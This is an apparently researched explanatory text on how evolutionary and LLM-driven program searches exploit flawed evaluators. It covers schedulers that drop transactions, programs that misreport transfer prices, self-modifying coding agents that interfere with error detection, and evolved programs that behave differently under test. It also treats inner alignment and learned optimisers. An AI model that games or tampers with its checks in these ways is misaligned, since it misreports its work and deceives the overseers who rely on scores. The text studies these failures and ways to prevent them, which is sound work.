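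The best-documented case comes from the experiments by Oved, Pony and colleagues that compared three evolutionary systems. In the transaction-scheduling task, a program has to order 100 database transactions in each of three workloads so that they finish quickly. The score is 1,000,000/(1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the schedule takes. The evaluator checked that a schedule was a permutation of the transactions it contained, meaning that none appeared twice. It didn't check that they were all there. A schedule with only one transaction passes this check and takes almost no time. These were the best programs from 40 runs of each system, according to Oved and colleagues:

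| System | Score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |

The higher a program scored, the less work it did. AdaEvolve's extreme result is easy to spot, but OpenEvolve's is not, because its score looks like an ordinary improvement of 13 percent. Its program left out about 45 transactions in one workload and handled the other two workloads properly.

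The exploit appeared in only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs, but it raised AdaEvolve's average score per run to 4,766, above EvoX's 4,255 and OpenEvolve's 4,229. If both exploits scored about 21,000, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would have put AdaEvolve last of the three.

Correcting an evaluator can shrink the winner's lead without changing the ranking. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports flaws in several evaluators used in earlier studies. On a signal-processing task, the paper's own system scored 0.926 with the original evaluator, and the best competitor scored 0.823. With the corrected evaluator, they scored 0.795 and 0.779. All five systems compared stayed in the same order, but the winner's lead fell from 0.103 to 0.016. Each system was run only once, so a gap that small could be luck.

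Candidates with more control over their surroundings have more ways to raise their scores without meeting the goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025, evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. Its developers reported cases of what they called objective hacking, in which an agent raised its score by interfering with how the evaluator detected errors instead of making fewer errors. Deleting the files with the correct answers is the same kind of exploit.

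### How often a run ends in an exploit

Few studies have counted exploits. In a second paper, Oved and colleagues checked the best program from each run on all five of their tasks, with GPT-5 mini as the language model:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM (scheduling language-model requests) | Answering as few as 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
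| Transaction scheduling | Leaving out transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | Sending none of the data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Misreporting the price of the transfer | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | No invalid results | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangles | No invalid results | 0 of 120 |

The rates run from zero to 18 percent and depend on the model as well as the evaluator. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning transaction schedulers the researchers checked were complete, while three Cloudcast winners misreported their price. Five tasks are too few for a general estimate, but they do show that someone who runs one of these systems once and takes the best program has a real chance of getting an exploit if the evaluator is weak and little chance if it is thorough.

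In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) counted exploits among all the programs in a run, not only the winners. Their system, Vesper, uses coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run programs and correct their own mistakes. The task was again to pack 26 circles into a square. With GPT-5.2-Codex, a second agent that reviewed the programs rejected an average of 7.8 percent of them as exploits in one setting and 16.6 percent in another, but it rejected none with a weaker model.

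In runs without a reviewer, the stronger model's top scores went above 10 billion, while the weaker model's were about 2.636, close to the best known packing. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. This is plausible, since finding a flaw takes some skill, but they tested only two models on one task, with two runs in each setting.

Oved and colleagues found no exploits on the same packing problem. Their evaluator checked the circles itself. Vesper's agents, by contrast, worked in a copy of the repository that held both the algorithm and the evaluation code, so they could study the evaluation code or even change it. How often exploits occur therefore depends partly on the setup, not only on the task.

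### Why selection amplifies a flaw

An evaluator can be right about almost every candidate and still pick a bad winner. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit. Among 8,000 independent candidates, the chance of at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^8,000 ≈ 0.55

If an exploit scores higher than every legitimate candidate, the search returns the exploit. Even when the evaluator's error rate is only 0.01 percent, a large enough search returns a useless result more than half the time. With 200 candidates, the chance is 2 percent. Testing more candidates improves the best legitimate one, but also makes the search more likely to return an exploit.

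Valid candidates also have an upper limit on their scores, which exploits can exceed. Non-overlapping circles inside a square of area 1 have a total area of at most 1, so the radii of 26 such circles can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. A program that exploits the evaluator can report a sum of 10 billion. In transaction scheduling, the best complete schedule scored 4,386, and no ordering of the transactions would have brought it near 21,277.

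This effect comes from taking the maximum, so it applies to independent sampling too. Evolution adds a second effect, because an exploit has descendants. Suppose the population has 40 programs, and each generation every exploit produces one copy that still exploits the score and replaces a program that does the intended task. One exploit becomes 2, then 4, 8, 16 and 32, and after six generations all 40 programs are exploits. Copies usually do still exploit the score, because a program that skips 99 transactions out of 100 can change in many ways and still skip them.

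In the worst of the transaction-scheduling runs that Oved and colleagues examined, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all the candidates had the score it produced. The run also had no legitimate high-scoring program to use instead. When they recalculated their results, they dropped three runs entirely because the upper part of the archive contained only exploits.

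A takeover isn't inevitable. In the Vesper runs without a reviewer, programs with scores above 10 billion could become parents, yet the best valid packing in those runs was as good as any Vesper found. Vesper divides its programs among five islands, which may have slowed the spread.

Small studies miss these exploits because the exploits are rare and selection is strong. Three runs picked at random from AdaEvolve's 40 would have had a 15 percent chance of including the exploit. Oved and colleagues count this as a reason to do many runs, since their 40 runs exposed a flaw in the evaluator that most smaller experiments would have missed.

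### Validity checks and repeated tests

The obvious remedy is a better validity check. The transaction scheduler needed only a one-line test that all 100 transactions were present. The evaluators for circle packing and Heilbronn triangles already checked each result, for example by confirming that every point was inside the triangle. Oved and colleagues examined 240 winning programs on these tasks and found none that were invalid. This is good evidence that checks work when the rules are simple and complete.

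Most rules are hard to write down, and a check excludes only the violations that someone has thought of. Experts tend to overlook the ones that seem too absurd to mention. In one anecdote that Lehman and colleagues collected, William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a model that calculated the energy of any arrangement, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists changed the model to rule this out, the search found low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. In another anecdote, an evolved lens system was twice as good as published designs and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

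Researchers who find a flaw after a search can run the programs again with a better check. Oved and colleagues did this without testing all 200 programs in each run. They went through the programs in order and re-ran one only if its recorded score was higher than that of the best program that had passed so far, which took about six tests per run. Before this audit, AdaEvolve's best transaction scheduler had scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling with the same number of tokens, and OpenEvolve's had scored 1.14 times as high. The audit lowered both figures to 1.02. EvoX, whose winning programs were all complete, stayed at 1.04 and moved into first place.

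Running a program again reveals only the faults that the new test checks for. In the Cloudcast task, a program plans how to send data across a network as cheaply as possible, and the evaluator calculated the price from network data that the program submitted. Some programs submitted prices far below the real ones. They passed the test for whether all the data arrived, and a second run gave the same false price. Oved and colleagues caught these programs only by comparing the submitted network with the original. Seven of the winning Cloudcast programs could no longer run. Oved and colleagues recommend recording a measure during the search, such as the share of transactions completed, which would have made all their re-runs unnecessary.

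Repeated tests also fail if candidates can behave differently under test. Charles Ofria found this with self-copying programs. He wanted to prevent any program from copying itself faster than its parent, so the system measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs.

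Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the normal one. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that made them copy faster. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. The problem ended only when Ofria measured copying speeds in the normal environment and removed any program faster than its ancestors. Nobody had designed the programs to evade the test; they evolved that way because it removed only the fast programs it could detect.

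### Changing the measure

A validity check doesn't help when the measure is at fault, because the candidates don't break any rule. Li and colleagues changed their score to penalize programs whose correlation on large scales fell below an acceptable level. They report that this effectively eliminated the problem, but give no figures from before and after the change. In the final runs, a program evolved from a standard method raised their main measure of reconstruction quality from 0.752 to 0.924, and one evolved from a stronger method raised it from 0.933 to 0.959.

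The penalty worked because the researchers knew which scales mattered and by how much. A change that only excludes the last exploit can allow another. Krcah's first measure rewarded height, so towers scored well. He then measured the distance of the lowest block from the ground, which rewarded falling over. Karl Sims had a similar problem when he scored creatures on their average speed across land and evolved tall, rigid ones that fell over. He kept the measure but let each creature settle before he started measuring, which removed the energy that a tall creature gets from its starting position. This addressed the cause and was more effective than a height limit would have been, since a creature just under the limit could still have gained speed by falling.

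A new measure also makes earlier results obsolete. Farahbakhsh and colleagues had to rerun every competing system with the corrected signal-processing evaluator. OpenEvolve's score rose from 0.642 to 0.729 while AgentDiscover's fell, so adjusting the old scores by a fixed amount would not have given the new ones.

### Review by a second agent

A reviewer can reject a program for reasons that nobody has written as a rule. In Vesper, a second coding agent reads each program after the evaluator scores it and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it rejects can't become parents. The reviewer uses the cheaper of the two models.

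Ishibashi and colleagues credit the review with better results for the stronger model, but the scores in their own table don't support this. They removed scores above 3 from the runs without a reviewer, and then compared the best sums of radii:

| Model | Access to records of earlier attempts | With reviewer | Without reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
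| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The reviewer never improved the best result, and it used part of the budget, so the search produced fewer programs. On this task, discarding impossible scores worked at least as well and took almost no computation. Designers can do this whenever they can prove an upper limit on the score of a valid candidate, as the area argument does for circles. A reviewer might still catch exploits that score below the limit, such as a packing with slight overlaps that scores 2.64.

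The reviewer's reliability is unknown, because Ishibashi and colleagues didn't measure how many exploits it missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected. Selection will also act on the reviewer's mistakes, because an exploit it misses can have descendants, just as Ofria's programs did when they passed his test. Human experts can also recognise nonsense without a written rule, but they can review far fewer candidates. When Marc Schoenauer evolved maps of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, the maps scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could take them for a solution.

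### Isolation and formal proof

Isolating the evaluator keeps candidates from tampering with it. In AgentDiscover, the agent that writes programs works in one sealed environment, and a server copies each finished program into another for testing. The agent can't access the evaluator's code or hidden test data, and it can't write scores into the shared records. Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed this to stop agents from interfering with their evaluation, and it would have prevented a program from deleting the files with the correct answers.

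Isolation doesn't fix a measure that rewards the wrong thing, because the search can find such a flaw from scores alone. Feldt's braking programs exploited one without access to the simulator's code. A more recent example is AgentDiscover's score of 0.926 with the original signal-processing evaluator, far above its score with the corrected one.

For some mathematical results, such as AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets, a proof can replace the evaluator's test. These constructions had to work for infinitely many prime numbers, and the evaluator could test only some of those primes. As a first check on Deep Think's proofs, Georgiev and colleagues compared its formulas for the sizes of the sets with the sizes they had computed for several primes. AlphaProof could produce a computer-checked version of the proof only because Lean's library already contained everything the proof relied on. In four dimensions,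 AlphaProof failed, and there was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes.

A proof is the strongest of these remedies, but it establishes only the statement that someone wrote down. For example, a program that always returns an empty list can easily be proved to return its output in sorted order. A proof that a program sorts its input must show that the output is in order and contains exactly the numbers in the input. A proof about an aircraft brake or an antenna would have to rely on a mathematical model of the physical world, and that model can have the same faults as a simulator.

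### Surprises worth keeping

A design with a suspiciously good score is sometimes a good design. Babak Hodjat evolved sets of rules for a multiplexer, a device that uses some of its inputs to choose which other input to pass on. Some solutions had fewer rules than seemed possible, so his team expected to find a fault in the scoring and tested one solution on every possible input. It was right every time. It needed fewer rules than the team had expected because it used the order in which the system applied them.

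Lehman and colleagues give several examples of this kind and argue that such surprises deserve study in their own right. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. They expected the classic solution, in which the robot steers gently left and right. Many robots instead reached the light by spinning in loops. Spinning kept working at high speeds where the classic method failed, tolerated differences between individual robots better, and left robots stuck in corners less often, even though it looks inefficient.

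Even real exploits can be useful for finding faults. Feldt's experience with the braking simulator led him to propose using evolution to test software, and his papers were later counted among the early work in search-based software engineering. An evolution strategy that played the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that made the game award points almost without limit. It raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million, and developers of the original game said they hadn't known about the bug.

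Strict checks can exclude good solutions that the designer didn't expect, along with exploits. When Cully and colleagues built their map of gaits for a six-legged robot, they sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty. MAP-Elites filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait could be well suited to a robot with damaged feet, but an evaluator that required the robot to stay upright would have rejected it.

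## Systems that work only under the conditions of the test

Even if the evaluator makes no errors, a candidate with a perfect score can fail in use, because the score covers only the inputs and conditions tested. A Boolean function of ten inputs has 1,024 rows in its truth table. If the designer tests 100 of them, every function that is right on those 100 rows gets a perfect score, whatever it outputs on the other 924. There are 2^924 such functions, or about 10^278, and only one is right on every row. On average, they get half of the untested rows right, which is no better than guessing.

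Since these functions get the same score, the encoding and the variation operators determine which one the search finds. Suppose the designer in the XOR example forgets to test the row where both inputs are 1. OR gives the same outputs as XOR on the other three rows, so circuits for either function get a perfect score. Of the 57,600 four-gate candidates, 784 compute OR and 32 compute XOR. A random pick from the candidates with a perfect score would compute the wrong function 96 percent of the time. A penalty for extra gates would make this worse, because OR takes only three gates.

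Designers can estimate the error on untested inputs by holding some tests back, as Helmuth and Spector did with their programming problems. A program that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 random tests. But if the designer tests 100 such programs to find one that passes, about five will pass by luck. The estimate also applies only to inputs from the same source and under the same conditions as the tests.

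### Thompson's tone circuit

Those conditions include physical ones that people don't usually think of as inputs. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of logic cells that software can configure and connect. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 cells. A genotype of 1,800 bits set each cell's function and its connections to its four neighbours.

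The output had to be a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock or external timing components, but Thompson provided neither. A cell passes on a signal within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. To distinguish tones this slow, the circuit had to rely on loops among its own cells.

The evaluator loaded each genotype onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Earlier experiments had failed with a cruder score that recorded only whether the output counted as logic 0 or 1. None of the 50 random circuits in the first generation could do the task. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked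 right on an oscilloscope, apart from occasional spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

He then fixed cell outputs at constant values to find which cells the circuit needed to work. It needed only 32. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he fixed them. In one case it got much worse, although that cell's output was not connected to anything. These cells may have influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but Thompson did not establish which. Circuits from the middle of the run had also produced waveforms that he says would look absurd to a digital designer. Evolution had used the cells as groups of transistors, with all their electrical quirks, rather than as logic gates.

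This made the circuit very small but also dependent on the conditions of the test. During evolution the chip's temperature stayed within 5 degrees of 31 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The output became unsteady for the 10 kHz tone at 43 °C and for the 1 kHz tone at 23.5 °C. The circuit handled new frequencies better than new temperatures. At its normal temperature, it gave a steady 5 volts for everything above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for everything below 1.6 kHz, although evolution had tested it on only two frequencies.

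Thompson also suspected that the circuit would not work on another chip of the same type, since no two chips have identical electrical properties. To investigate, he moved the final population to a different region of the same chip, and the best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit therefore depended somewhat on its particular piece of silicon, but in this experiment Thompson did not try a second chip, where the differences might be larger.

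To remedy this, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that selection would favour circuits that worked on all of them. He thought he had good reason to expect this to work, but had not yet tried it.

### The gap between simulated and real robots

Thompson's circuit used physical effects that a simulator would probably have left out. A robot controller evolved in simulation may instead rely on effects that exist only in the simulator. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether random noise in the simulator helps prevent this. They simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across, using equations fitted to measurements of its sensors and motors. They evolved neural networks for avoiding obstacles and for driving towards a lamp, then loaded them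 into the real robot.

The simulator had either no noise, as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, or twice that much. They did five runs for each task and noise level. They then gave each network a mark out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation, and another for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulated one. These are the averages:

| Task | Noise in the simulator | Behaviour in simulation | Match with the real robot |
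|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Driving to the lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Driving to the lamp | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Driving to the lamp | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best match on both tasks. The marks are subjective and each average covers only five networks, but two of the failures show why the noise level matters. Without noise, one simulated robot circled its arena forever by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it strayed from this route and hit objects on the side where its network was blind. With double noise, one simulated robot reached the lamp only because random jumps in its readings sometimes pushed both light sensors over a threshold at once, driving it forwards. The real sensors rarely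 crossed the threshold together, and the real robot jittered from side to side. Extra noise therefore doesn't always make a design more reliable, because candidates can come to depend on it.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, set out sufficient conditions for a controller to transfer from simulation to a real robot. He simulates accurately only the features that the behaviour needs and varies everything else at random from one trial to the next, so a controller that relies on a badly simulated feature scores poorly. This also addresses the worry that an accurate simulator for a more complicated robot might take more time to build and run than it saves.

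Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux introduced another method, the transferability approach, in 2013. It has two objectives, the score in simulation and the expected match with reality. The program occasionally tries a controller on the real robot and measures how far its behaviour differs from the simulation. It uses these measurements to predict the difference for the other candidates. The method found controllers that worked well in reality after about ten physical trials, both for a small wheeled robot and for one that walks on four legs.

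Researchers can also finish the search on the real robot. Jakobi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which controllers for the Khepera transferred badly from simulation but became reliable after a few more generations in the real world. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* suggests that this hybrid may be the best compromise between speed and accuracy. Husbands and colleagues found simulators for robots with cameras hard to build and slow to run, so they evolved their camera-guided robot entirely in the real world. They hung it from a motorised frame so that tests could continue for long periods without tangling the cables.

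### Program repairs that pass their tests

Software has no such physical gap, because it runs the same way in a test as in use, but it usually has far more possible inputs than anyone can test. One study tried GenProg, the system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, on 105 faults in real programs and reported that it repaired 55. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) later re-examined 414 patches by GenProg in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Flaws in the evaluator had let through 304 patches that did not pass their tests. Of the 110 that did pass, only 5 were correct, and these repaired two of the faults.

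Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 had the same effect as deleting code or making the program stop or return early. Often the test that exposed a fault was the only one that used the faulty feature, so a patch could pass by disabling the feature. One group of patches removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, an image library, which reopened an old security hole that could let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

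Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a much simpler system that only removes functionality. Its systematic deletion did at least as well on these faults as GenProg's evolutionary search. Kali's patches passed all the tests for 27 faults and were correct for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. The researchers corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. One possible reason is that GenProg's encoding could not express most of the correct patches. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the faults, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. The score also gave little guidance, because most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so there were no intermediate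 scores between the original program and a successful patch.

Information from outside the tests did help. Prophet, a system that learned from past human patches what successful ones tend to look like, produced correct patches for 14 of the faults. People can work with weak tests because they know what the program is for and don't count deleting a feature as a repair. Language models probably bring some of the same knowledge to program evolution, but a wrong patch that passes every test still gets the same score as a right one.

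### Learning from small cases

Mathematicians often want a program that works for every size n, but an evaluator can test only some sizes. AlphaEvolve's "generalizer mode" scores each program on many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues hoped the system would find a pattern in its best solutions for small n and turn it into a construction for all n.

Georgiev and colleagues found that programs generalised better when they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small values of n. They call this "less is more". They limited the examples the system could draw on, not the range of sizes on which they tested programs. A likely explanation is that a language model with solutions for many sizes can write a program that handles each one as a special case. With only small examples, it needs a general rule to do well on large sizes. They report the finding from several problems but give no figures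 for runs with and without the restriction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

They also got much better results when one run covered a family of related problems, such as placing different numbers of points in different numbers of dimensions. A method that works for one combination is often a good starting point for another, and a trick that suits only one combination adds little to the overall score.

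Small cases can still mislead. AlphaEvolve reproduced a published construction of Nikodym sets and improved it slightly, using heuristics that happened to work well for small primes. One of its Kakeya constructions, by contrast, provably works for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It uses at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 of the p³ points, or at most 53 of 125 when p = 5.

### Checking a structure that nobody designed

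The modules that make a system easier to design also make it easier to check, because an engineer can test each part and work out what the whole will do. Thompson's circuit had neither separate modules nor a clock to synchronize its parts. Miller (2019), in *The alchemy of computation*, presents the use of interactions that are "not known in advance" as a strength of this kind of search, but people are unlikely to test for an interaction they don't know about.

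A designer can avoid the problem in a small digital circuit by testing every row of its truth table. The evolved circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers has only 64 rows. A circuit for two 32-bit numbers has 2^64, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. Engineers can sometimes prove that such a circuit is correct, but only by assuming that every gate is ideal. They would learn little about Thompson's circuit from such a proof, because its cells did not behave like ideal gates.

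How well people can understand an evolved system depends largely on its size. Inman Harvey and his co-authors on the Khepera experiments explained why their light-seeking network jittered. Harvey's view, reported in Discover, that nobody can analyse how evolved robots work is therefore too strong for small ones. Thompson also identified the cells that his circuit needed, but he did not explain how all of them affected the output.

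Sometimes the designer can check a system's results instead of understanding the system. A program that finds a record circle packing, for example, needs to work only once. But a robot controller has to keep responding to new situations, and nobody can check every action before the robot takes it.

### Learned optimisers

Thompson's circuit worked badly when it got too hot, as did the Khepera when it left its route. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a system could instead remain competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong aim.

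"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. A program that plans a route by comparing possible routes is an optimiser. A bottle cap is not, even though it reliably keeps water in the bottle, because its inventor did the searching for a good design. The two differ in their internal structure, so a score that depends only on outputs can't be used to tell which kind of system a search has found.

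They argue that a search may produce an optimiser even if nobody intended it to, because planning ahead helps with some tasks. The designer chooses the score but does not write the optimiser's internal objective, and any internal objective that leads to high scores in training can survive selection. Once training ends, the score has no further influence, so the system will follow its internal objective even if this conflicts with the score in new conditions.

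Suppose a designer trains a robot to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. A robot that learned to reach doors and one that learned to reach red things would earn the same score in all of these mazes, just as OR and XOR did on the three tested rows. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the second robot would navigate skilfully to a red object and ignore the door.

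Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this from the problem of a badly chosen score. In their terms, the outer alignment problem is the gap between what the designer wants and what the score measures, and the inner alignment problem is the gap between the score and the system's internal objective. A score that measured exactly what the designer wants would solve the outer problem but not the inner one.

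AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication gives a harmless example of two such objectives, since the evolved program minimised an error measure while the evaluator mainly counted multiplications. Hubinger and colleagues set aside cases like this, where the task is to search. This case was also easy to supervise, because the internal objective was written in ordinary code and anyone could check the resulting methods. A neural network's internal objective, if it had one, would be hidden in its weights.

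They cite biological evolution as a precedent. Evolution roughly selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out responses that evolution has already selected. Human brains also plan, and few people's plans aim at spreading their genes. Some people decide not to have children, which may be a very poor choice for genetic fitness. Selection for one outcome has therefore produced optimisers with other aims.

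Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to stand up to "intense scrutiny". They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen. One case is enough for that, but it doesn't show how often the same thing would happen in machine learning. They say the conditions under which training produces optimisers are very poorly understood. They also assume that a system that searches internally will have a coherent objective, and acknowledge that this assumption needs more study.

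The two processes also differ in ways that weaken the comparison. Genes do not specify most of what a person comes to know and want, because the brain learns a great deal during life. Training usually sets a network's weights directly, so the score shapes the finished system more closely. Most networks are also trained by gradient descent, which works differently from mutation and selection, although this objection matters little for networks that researchers evolve.

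Evolution also had no designer who could foresee new conditions and test for them. A designer who realises that colour might matter can add blue doors to the training mazes. This would remove the preference for red, but not any other wrong objective that still matches the score in all the new mazes.
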